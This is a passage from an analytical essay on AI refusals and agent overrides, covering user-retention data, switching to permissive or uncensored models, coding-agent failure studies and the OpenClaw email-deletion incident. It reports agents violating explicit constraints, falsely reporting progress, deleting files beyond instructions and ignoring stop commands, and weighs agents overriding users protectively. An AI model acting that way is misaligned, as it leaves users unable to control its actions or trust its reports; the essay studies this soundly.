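| Model | Conversations | Would have continued after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | 34% | 17% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | 28% | 14% | 13.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 30% | 18% | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky prompts | 31% | 21% | 9.8 |
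| GPT-4o | WildChat, general sample | 18% | 10% | 7.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 30% | 22% | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky prompts | 10% | 7% | 2.9 |

Most of these users would have stopped after one reply even without a refusal. But for the two oldest GPT-4 versions, a refusal halved the share who continued the conversation.

In the other six combinations, the effect could have been zero, though users may still have minded in some of them. For GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model, the estimated loss was only 0.2 points, but only very roughly 2% of those users would have continued even after an answer, so a refusal could hardly lower the figure. The estimate was also close to zero for the only model not trained to behave as an assistant.

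Comparing users who met a refusal with users who did not can greatly exaggerate the effect of refusals on leaving. For Koala-13B, the unadjusted gap was 21 points, but after adjustment it was about 3 points and not distinguishable from zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, and their prompts are also refused most often. A company that looked only at the unadjusted gap would blame refusals for departures that would have happened anyway. Adjustment changed the gap much less for the older GPT-4 versions.

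### Users who push on

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, users were an estimated 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes this to a group of persistent users. About 41% of the messages they sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model reply again, often with what it had just refused to provide. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated the request or pressed harder for it. Attempts to get around the safety rules made up 17% of messages after a refusal and 5% after an answer. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points.

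Continuing the conversation after a refusal is therefore weak evidence that a user is satisfied. A bookkeeper who responds to a refusal by typing "just delete it" counts as a user who stayed. Across all 13 combinations, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried jailbreak-style tactics. Complaints were about eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer.

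The measure can also count users as gone when they have not left. If the bookkeeper closes the conversation and sends the same request in a new one, the first conversation ends at the refusal. Deshmukh and colleagues found that resends worked more often when the model had no memory of refusing, so some users have good reason to start again. Others may have deleted the folder by hand, opened another model or given up. The logs do not distinguish these cases, which have very different effects on the invoices.

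The results also don't show how many people close their accounts. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange, and 90% followed three or fewer. That suggests customers who leave do so after few failures, but it doesn't show how many others had the same failures and stayed.

The conversations all began in English and date from 2023 to 2025, long before the current models. They come from websites with ties to research, which attract enthusiasts and testers. The estimates would also be wrong if both the model's decision and the user's persistence depended on some feature of the prompt not accounted for in the analysis.

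The method works least well for models that refuse predictably. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few comparable conversations with answers. The strongest evidence therefore concerns refusals of prompts the model might also have answered. People may be more willing to accept a refusal when the danger is obvious, or they may leave faster once they see that trying again is hopeless. A company could repeat the analysis on its own logs for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. It could also measure departure over a longer period if it found a way to separate the effect of one refusal from the effects of later events.

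### Choosing between two replies

Users rarely prefer a refusal when they see it beside another model's answer. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous models' replies to the same prompt and vote for one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. Ethical refusals, where the model declined for reasons such as safety or law, won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. Technical refusals, where the model lacked the information or ability to answer, won 16%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons against an ordinary answer.

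The bookkeeper's agent could delete the folder but declines because it expects harm, so its refusal resembles an ethical refusal. Users may resent a refusal more when it sounds like a judgement of their request than when the model can't do the job. Pasch suggests this explanation, but the votes don't show people's reasons.

Ethical refusals lost slightly less often when the prompt was more clearly dangerous. They won 11% of comparisons when a moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. For prompts about illegal activity, they won 15%. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool had not flagged, such as jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and many of these refusals were probably mistaken overrides. Longer refusals also did better. But even on flagged prompts, refusals lost far more often than they won, and someone who wants a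 harmful answer will vote for the model that gives it, so the votes don't show whether a refusal was right.

A vote is also much easier than a switch. The voter already has the other reply on the screen. In ordinary use, the bookkeeper sees only the refusal and has to decide whether to open another model, upload the folder and explain the task again. Voters also don't give up a subscription or past conversations, and they don't have to keep using the model they vote for. Nahar and colleagues found that people strongly disliked individual refusals but rated systems that refused about as highly as one that never did. Pasch's 4% is better evidence about people who already have two assistants open, and can compare the refusal directly with an answer, than about people like the bookkeeper.

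### How many people have an alternative

Many people have a second assistant. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, with smaller shares for Grok, Claude and Character.ai. The seven shares add up to 116% of adults, but only about half of adults use any chatbot, so chatbot users must use more than two on average.

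Enthusiasts use more assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025, recruiting them mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Among the 170 who gave complete answers about their use, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and the average was 2.83. In a questionnaire in *LLMartini* (2025), 93% of respondents used two or more models concurrently.

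Refusals are one reason to switch to another model. When Awan and colleagues asked for the most frustrating limitation of chat models, 15% of the 170 comments were about censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. Only false or invented information came up more often, at 22%. Grok's users rated its content policy their most important reason for choosing it, though only 26 people answered that question.

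People also leave for reasons unrelated to their own requests. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose after OpenAI announced a partnership with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. If more users leave after a company changes what its model refuses, that is therefore weak evidence that the change made them leave, unless the company can rule out other events.

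People who have tried several assistants may not have more than one ready to use. According to eMarketer's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out*, only 6.4% of people with the ChatGPT app also had Claude on their phones. That figure covers just one alternative and excludes use in web browsers. PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026) argues that most people start with one platform and stop there. Among its 840 respondents, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Copilot. That is an average of about 1.6 of the three per respondent, though many could still have used only one.

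Even people with several assistants often prefer to stay with one. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten regular users of at least two models to keep a diary for four days and then interviewed them. All ten had a main model and used others for particular jobs, such as checking a fact or polishing a text. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their background to another one didn't seem worth the effort. One, a wildlife photographer, thought he could teach Claude about his interest in birds in a day, but found the idea too annoying. Three participants tended to blame their own wording for a poor result and tried again with the same model.

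This study was small and did not cover refusals, but it suggests that users often leave in stages. The bookkeeper might use another model only for deletions and keep giving the agent invoices to send. The bookkeeper's account would stay open, but the agent would no longer get the requests it was most likely to object to.

### Finding a model that says yes

Another model is useful to the bookkeeper only if it will do the job. Models differ in which requests they refuse, even when all of them can fulfil the request. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes a July 2026 audit of five chatbots. When asked to imitate living authors, ChatGPT and Perplexity refused, Claude and Copilot complied with caveats, and Gemini complied without any. A user with access to both ChatGPT and Gemini could get around ChatGPT's refusal in a minute by switching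 to Gemini.

Another option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the most advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, and that people can use them without oversight. Some are shared in versions that refuse less. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used an automatic classifier to identify 11,598 such models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used these models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious.

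These counts show that determined users have more permissive models to switch to. They don't show how many users switch, since some models may have hardly any users and others a great many. The other 75% of applications were not explicitly malicious, so it would be wrong to treat everyone who looks for a more permissive model as dangerous.

An agent's refusal blocks a request more effectively when every other available model refuses it too. Suppose a user tries two other models, and each refuses independently 90% of the time. At least one complies with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one of them always complies, the probability is 100%, however strict the other is. The most permissive model a user knows about and is willing to use can therefore matter more than how strict models are on average.

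### The harm that moves elsewhere

When a user takes a harmful request elsewhere, the agent has prevented only part of the harm, or none. Let r be the probability that a harmful request is carried out anyway after the override, and let H′ be the harm done by the alternative route. The override prevents H, but rH′ occurs instead on average, so the harm prevented is

H − rH′.

Losing invoices that the tax office wants does harm H = 9. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the bookkeeper gets rid of them another way after the override. If the other route does the same harm, the override prevents 9 − 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 units on average, half of what it seemed to prevent. If the other route does 20 units of harm, for example because the bookkeeper turns to a careless program that deletes the whole archive, the result is 9 − 0.5 × 20 = −1, so the override makes things slightly worse on average.

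With H′ at 20, the override prevents harm only if r is below 9/20, or 45%. If H′ is no greater than H, an override can't increase the harm from this source, even if every user finds another way.

The same calculation applies to mistaken overrides. If the deletion is harmless, the bookkeeper can do it by hand and recover the 1 unit of benefit, less the extra effort. In the earlier example of a hundred requests, if half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones go ahead elsewhere with the same results, overriding prevents 90 units of harm instead of 180 and gives up 40 units of benefit instead of 80. The net gain falls from 100 to 50, before subtracting anyone's time. If the alternative does 20 units of harm on each harmful request it carries out, the overrides add 20 units of harm and still give up 40 units of benefit, for a net loss of 60.

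An agent that looks only at its own record would miss all of this. It never deleted the invoices, so it would count the override as harm prevented. Measuring r requires following the request after it leaves the agent, which none of the surveys above did. They make a high r plausible for some requests but don't provide an estimate.

### Delay, effort and lost capability

An override can still be effective when an alternative exists, because the user has to keep wanting the result, make the effort to look elsewhere, and find something that can do the job. Suppose the bookkeeper still wants to delete the folder the next day with probability 0.9, then makes the effort with probability 0.8, and finds a route that works with probability 0.7. The probability that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, so together the obstacles would stop about half of such users, though each alone would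 stop 30% at most.

Delay also gives people time to learn more. The tax office may write, or the accountant may mention an audit. If the agent explained its refusal, the bookkeeper can consider the warning before trying again. Suppose the bookkeeper always deletes the folder by hand after a refusal but first sets aside most of the recent invoices, reducing the harm from 9 to 3. The override then prevents 6 units of harm even though r is 1.

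A less capable alternative may do less harm or more. Someone who needs expert help to hurt other people will usually achieve less with a weaker model, so H′ is smaller. The lag between open-weight and closed models matters most in these cases, although a lag of several months may only postpone the harm. When a request endangers the user by mistake, lost capability can raise H′. Even a weak agent can delete the bookkeeper's folder, but it may be less likely to notice which files are important.

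Obstacles may also mainly stop the people whose requests would do the least harm. Suppose half of the harmful requests would do 2 units of harm each and come from people who give up easily, and the other half would do 16 units each and come from people who never give up. The average harm is 9 and r is 0.5, as before. But the harm done elsewhere averages 16, so overriding prevents only 9 − 0.5 × 16 = 1 unit per request, not 4.5. The persistent GPT-3.5 users in Kireyev's data show that some people treat a refusal as a small obstacle, but the data don't show that their requests were more harmful than those of people who gave up.

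Harmless users meet the same obstacles, and if they have less reason to persist, more of them will give up and more of the benefit will be lost for good. An agent can reduce this loss by offering a safer way to do the same job, such as moving the folder to a backup drive. The bookkeeper then has less reason to go elsewhere, and H′ doesn't arise.

### Who stays

Departures also change the mix of remaining users. Suppose an agent starts with 900 users who make harmless requests and 100 who make harmful ones. Each round, 10% of the harmless users leave but only 3% of the harmful users do, perhaps because the harmful users have fewer alternatives or are more willing to argue. No new users join.

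| Rounds | Harmless users | Harmful users | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 810 | 97 | 11% |
| 5 | 531 | 86 | 14% |
| 10 | 314 | 74 | 19% |
| 20 | 109 | 54 | 33% |

The share of harmful users nearly doubles in ten rounds, even though their number falls by about a quarter. Losing 586 harmless users prevents no additional harm, but the requests the agent still receives are more likely to be harmful on average. If each kind of user keeps writing the same messages, a message that once implied a 20% chance of harm would now imply about 35%. An agent that updated its estimates correctly would override more often, which could drive away more harmless users.

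New users slow this process but don't necessarily stop it. If one in ten newcomers is harmful, as in the original population, the harmful share of users eventually settles at 27%, because harmful users stay longer than harmless ones.

This result depends on how often each group meets an override and how readily it leaves afterwards. Suppose 10% of users are harmful at the start, and the agent overrides harmful users in half of all rounds and harmless ones in only 5%. After an override, 20% of harmful users and 40% of harmless users leave, and nobody leaves otherwise. Each round, then, 10% of the harmful users leave but only 2% of the harmless ones. After ten rounds, the harmful share has fallen to about 4.5%, even though harmless users are twice as likely to leave when overridden. An agent with accurate judgement can therefore end up with a smaller share of harmful users, but with the same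 leaving rates, an agent that overrides both groups almost equally often would lose harmless users faster.

The closest evidence comes from the two groups of GPT-4o users in *RAW*. A refusal reduced continuation by 7.6 percentage points in the general sample and by 2.9 in the sample collected for its risky prompts. If the first group represents harmless users and the second harmful ones, the difference is in the direction the illustration assumes. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the groups also differed in how many users would have continued after an answer. As a share of those users, the reduction was about 42% in the general sample and 29% in the risky one, a much smaller relative difference.

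The groups also don't correspond well to harmless and harmful people. Kireyev analysed only prompts with some sign of risk, even in the general sample, where the median risk score was slightly higher than in the risky sample (0.18 versus 0.14). For GPT-4o mini, the estimated loss was larger in the risky sample (4.9 points versus 1.0), but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model. The data support this more general claim better than the claim that harmful users stay longer.

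Even if GPT-4o's two figures did describe harmless and harmful users, and stopping a conversation meant leaving for good, the harmful share would not necessarily rise. Harmless users would be about 2.6 times as likely as harmful ones to leave after each refusal, but harmful users would still leave faster if the agent refused them more than 2.6 times as often.

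## When agents break instructions during work

A user sees a chatbot's refusal immediately, but an agent that edits files and runs commands may work for an hour before anyone looks, so the user may discover an override only after it has taken effect. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent to delete the folder of old invoices and goes to lunch, and the agent moves the folder to the backup drive instead. The bookkeeper had no chance to object before the move or to mention that the accountant has copies.

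Agents also break instructions by mistake, and users find out just as late. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent followed shortcuts to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. It told the developer afterwards.

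Moving the invoices was a protective override. Deleting the live files violated an instruction and protected nobody, but users may respond to both in the same way.

### Why an override can look like a mistake

The bookkeeper who finds the folder on the backup drive can think of several explanations. The agent may have noticed that some invoices were recent. It may always archive old files, whatever the instruction. Or it may have confused this folder with one the bookkeeper wanted to keep.

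The agent can say why it moved the folder, but its reason is good evidence only if agents seldom give such reasons for their mistakes. Suppose 5% of an agent's departures from instructions are protective and the rest are errors or habits. It gives a convincing safety reason for 90% of the protective ones and, wrongly, for 10% of the others. When the bookkeeper hears such a reason, the chance that the departure really was protective is

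(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045/0.14 ≈ 32%.

The bookkeeper would be right to doubt it. If the agent gave safety reasons for only 1% of its errors and habits, the figure would rise to 83%. An agent's safety reasons for overriding users are therefore easier to believe if it reports its mistakes honestly.

Both kinds of departure also mean that the bookkeeper can no longer assume the agent has deleted a folder as instructed, and has to check.

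### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

The largest body of evidence on broken instructions comes from software development. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. The logs, which developers chose to make public, date from September 2024 to April 2026. Tang and colleagues looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did.

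The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. It had to quote the messages that showed each breakdown. In a second pass, it discarded claims that the quotations did not support, such as criticisms of the agent that the developer had never made. This left 16,118 of 29,896 candidate episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The model then labelled what went wrong in each episode, why, what damage it did and how it ended.

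The agent violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and others marked tasks as done before the developer approved them. An episode can belong to more than one row of the table.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
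| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran faulty commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Developers who work on the command line tend to hand over larger tasks, so their agents have more chances to depart from an instruction unobserved. The damage these agents did also reached systems outside the project more often, in about 8% of cases compared with under 2% for agents in code editors.

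Few of these episodes look like protective overrides. Tang and colleagues had no category for an agent that disobeys to prevent harm. Their closest category is the default-driven override, in which the agent follows its usual practice instead of the developer's explicit choice. It accounted for 4.91% of the constraint violations and 2.44% of all episodes. In one example, a developer wanted a minimal script, and the agent added checks for faulty data although the data was already clean. An agent might do that out of caution, but other examples are pure habit, such as typing commands in a form the developer's system does not accept.

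In most constraint violations (73.68%), the agent simply failed to follow a clear instruction. Some protective overrides may be hidden among the 27% of all episodes for which the model could not determine a cause, and its labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time. Even so, the great majority of these episodes appear to be errors. Developers who are used to such errors are likely to suspect another one when an agent does something unexpected for a good reason.

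### What the breakdowns cost and how they ended

In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm was extra work for the developer or lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the settings in a way that destroyed existing users' data.

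The boundary between wasted effort and minor damage is uncertain, because the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. The low rate of serious damage also depends on the developers having watched the agents and objected. Tang and colleagues warn that the same agents could do more harm on long tasks that nobody reviews while they are running.

The logs show a resolution for only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). Of these, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer pushed back. Developers took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Self-correction looks so rare partly because the method usually didn't count cases where the agent noticed and fixed its mistake before the developer objected.

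The logs also miss bad edits that developers repair by hand without complaining. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide small coding errors more often than broken constraints, which people tend to complain about. The 38.33% is therefore a share of complaints, and broken constraints probably make up a smaller share of all failures. Tang and colleagues also cite work by Baumann and colleagues in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. Developers discard code for many reasons, but many of these changes could be silent repairs.

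After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same project had another in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. The first breakdown may not have caused the second, since some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more. A developer who has just had a bad session may also check more closely and find more to object to, so part of the increase may come from the developer's own response.

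Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent per developer message, but constraint violations and false progress reports made up a growing share of them. In 27.56% of the episodes with a false report, the agent had also violated a constraint, and it typically said that it had met a condition when it hadn't. A user who relies on the agent's report would not notice such a violation until something else went wrong.

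### An agent that did not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent that was supposed to make suggestions. Fortune (2026) reports that she had told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting emails from her inbox. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

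Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the agent ran out of working memory because her inbox was so large, and lost her instruction to wait when it compressed the earlier part of the conversation. Nothing suggests that the agent was protecting her. PC Gamer adds that the single word "stop" reportedly aborts the agent, but Yue had typed variations of it.

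Yue had given the agent access to her real inbox because it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In the trust tally, she had counted its successes on an easy job as evidence of how it would do on a harder one.

The only change that Hindustan Times reports afterwards is that the agent wrote a rule into its permanent memory file, saying that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a file is less likely to disappear than a message in a long conversation, but it still works only if the agent follows it, and Yue's original instruction had asked for almost the same thing. A permission setting that blocks every deletion until the user clicks a button does not depend on what the agent remembers.

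### Taking back control

A user who no longer trusts an agent to follow instructions can correct it more often, limit what it can access or change, make it ask for approval, or take the task back. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that all four responses were common.

The user has to be watching to correct an agent in time. Of the developers surveyed, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They did so mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. Most corrections therefore concern departures from what the developer wanted, which include protective overrides. Wu and colleagues did not ask whether developers are more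 forgiving when the agent meant to protect them, so it remains an inference that developers treat protective overrides like other departures.

About 53% of the developers restricted what their agents could access. The bookkeeper could do the same by letting the agent read the invoices but not move or delete them. This prevents accidents like Yue's, but it also keeps the agent from doing useful work. It also changes how the agent can override the bookkeeper. An agent that can move a folder can put it somewhere safe, while one that can only delete it can either obey or refuse.

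Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was even more common, at 63%. This resembles *The Oversight Game*, except that the software forces the agent to ask.

A user's simplest response is to take the task back. In the survey, 38% of developers chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. Tang and colleagues found that developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked. This happened in 13.33% of such episodes whose ending was visible. The researchers suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to undo.

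### How checking uses up the time saved

Suppose sorting a month's invoices by hand takes a bookkeeper 90 minutes. Writing instructions for the agent and checking its work takes 30, so delegating saves an hour. Then the agent overrides the order to delete the old folder, and the bookkeeper makes it ask before every move or deletion. The next job involves 40 of these, and the bookkeeper spends 1.5 minutes on each. That adds 40 × 1.5 = 60 minutes, which cancels the time saved by delegating.

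In the earlier examples, each ordinary job was worth 0.1 units to the bookkeeper, but checking has reduced that to zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bookkeeper would lose about 0.76 units by checking for ten jobs, and by checking for fifteen, slightly more than the 1 unit that overriding the deletion gained on average. A bookkeeper who never stopped checking would lose 1.9 units, the same as if they had left the agent and found no replacement.

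After a genuine mistake, some of that checking may save more time than it takes. If a mistake takes five hours to fix and the checks always catch it, an hour of checking per job is worthwhile when the agent would make such a mistake in more than one job in five. A protective override is not evidence that the agent makes such mistakes, so the bookkeeper who misreads it as a mistake spends the same hour checking but saves less time.

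Some developers report losses on this scale without any particular incident. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved. 17% of junior developers said the same, though they may have missed problems that senior developers would have caught.

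Quicker forms of checking would keep most of the time saved. If the agent listed all 40 changes in one plan and the bookkeeper took ten minutes to read it, the bookkeeper would still save 50 of the 60 minutes.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

A user who makes an agent ask for approval before every action may soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of its plans. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

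An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that Anthropic was preparing to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than the bookkeeper because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But a bookkeeper who faces 40 requests per job could well become less careful too. The hour of checking would then shrink to a few minutes, and most of the protection it gave would be lost.

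Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people who supervise automated systems for a long time also lose the skills they need to spot errors. For example, a bookkeeper who has not sorted invoices for a year may no longer know which ones the tax office is likely to want. Their argument draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and they ran no experiment of their own.

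In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. We can't tell from a single survey which came first, and developers who approve freely may run into more problems. Still, the result casts doubt on whether reading about someone else's emptied inbox is enough to make people check more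 carefully.

A user's own loss may have more effect. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, let Claude Code make changes to his website from start to finish. A setup error on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live system, including its database. Grigorev concluded that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he writes that recovery took about 24 hours and that he now pays 10% more for faster technical support. The agent made a damaging mistake but didn't ignore an order to stop, so the case doesn't show how he would have reacted to an override that protected the database.

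### What makes people loosen control

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. More frequent interruptions therefore do not necessarily mean that a user has lost trust in the agent.

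How much autonomy people give agents depends far more on the person than on the type of work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. The same override might lead one bookkeeper to withdraw all the agent's permissions and another to change nothing.

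Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable work, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. An agent that overrides an instruction can still provide the last two. If it moves the folder to the backup drive and says so at once, the bookkeeper can see what happened and reverse it in seconds. If it falsely reported that the folder was gone, the bookkeeper would not know what had happened or that it could be reversed.

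People tend to want an agent to stop and ask in situations that have gone wrong for them before. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted the agent to check in whenever it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

Software can make this adjustment automatically. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from each approval and denial when to ask again. Three denials on one file make it ask more often about similar changes, and five approvals on another make it ask less. Of 21 engineers surveyed before the agent was designed, 11 wanted check-ins only at key milestones.

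Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file operations, using an invented history of decisions by a cautious developer. A separate language model judged that four of the operations needed approval. Hedwig asked for approval six times, including for all four of those operations. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked for approval only for two of the four. When the invented developer was permissive, Hedwig made four unnecessary requests and Claude Code made none. No real developers took part, so the test does not show whether people would find the extra questions worthwhile.

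Such a system helps the bookkeeper by limiting the agent's reaction to the kind of work that caused the dispute. After a dispute over deleted invoices, the agent would ask more often about deletions but send invoices as before. However, the system learns from the bookkeeper's response, so if the bookkeeper mistakes a protective override for an error, it will learn that the override was wrong.

A rule that the user knows in advance avoids that confusion. Anthropic's automatic check never approves certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A developer who wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command by hand. Because the rule is public, a developer who is blocked by it has little reason to think the agent has misunderstood.

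## Long experience with overrides in cars and hospitals

Most studies of language models follow their users for a single session. Cars and hospital computers have blocked and corrected people for decades, and in some cases researchers have checked months or years later how many users had found a way around them. These users couldn't argue with the machine, so they unplugged it, tricked it or switched it off. Such a bypass can do more damage than a successful retry because it often lasts. A driver who unplugs the device once may lose its protection on every later trip.

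### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, about a fifth of people in American cars wore a lap belt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first required a warning light and buzzer. Drivers could turn these off for good by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. NHTSA then required a starter interlock on all cars of the 1974 model year. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), these cars would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or buckled the belt.

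NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board found only one NHTSA-funded comparison, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on about 50% with a buzzer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars by telephone. In 33% of cases someone had disabled the seat-belt interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% of drivers left it working but tricked it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or hooking it to the door handle.

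The most common reasons they gave were inconvenience and discomfort, each cited by 12% of all drivers, followed by short trips at 11%. Another 6% wanted to start the engine for some other purpose, such as warming it up or moving the car in the driveway. Only 5% objected on principle. In addition, 9% of drivers said the interlock had kept their car from starting even with the belt fastened.

A bypass that takes effort once can save effort every day. If fastening the belt takes five seconds and a driver makes 1,500 trips a year, that adds up to about two hours, so a driver who spends ten minutes disconnecting a plug recovers that time within a month. People who drive more gain more from the bypass, and they used it more, even though they were also more exposed to crashes. Among drivers who covered at least 20,000 miles a year, 43% reported a disabled interlock, compared with 28% of those who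 drove less than 10,000.

Belt use in 1974 cars fell as the cars aged. Roadside observers in 19 cities recorded whether people in the front seats wore belts. The follow-up survey, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976), found that the share of people in 1974 cars wearing both lap and shoulder belts had dropped from 64% in February 1974 to 35% in June 1975. Even then, 43% wore at least a lap belt, compared with 20% in 1973 cars. The interlock can't account for all of that gap, because the 1974 cars also had a new belt that joined the lap and shoulder parts.

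Many of the bypasses disabled the seat belt reminder as well as the interlock. Among owners of 1975 cars sold with an interlock, only 52% still had it after about 11 months, and 36% had no warning system of any kind, so three quarters of those who lost the interlock had also lost the reminder. Westefeld and Phillips measured belt use and did not measure injuries, but a driver who disconnected the system and stopped buckling up would again have no belt on in a crash.

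Congress soon ended the requirement for everyone, including the 36% of drivers who viewed the interlock favourably. In October 1974, the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* barred federal safety standards from requiring interlocks or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds, and from accepting either as a way to comply. The law also prohibited dealers and garages from disabling required safety equipment, except interlocks and continuous buzzers.

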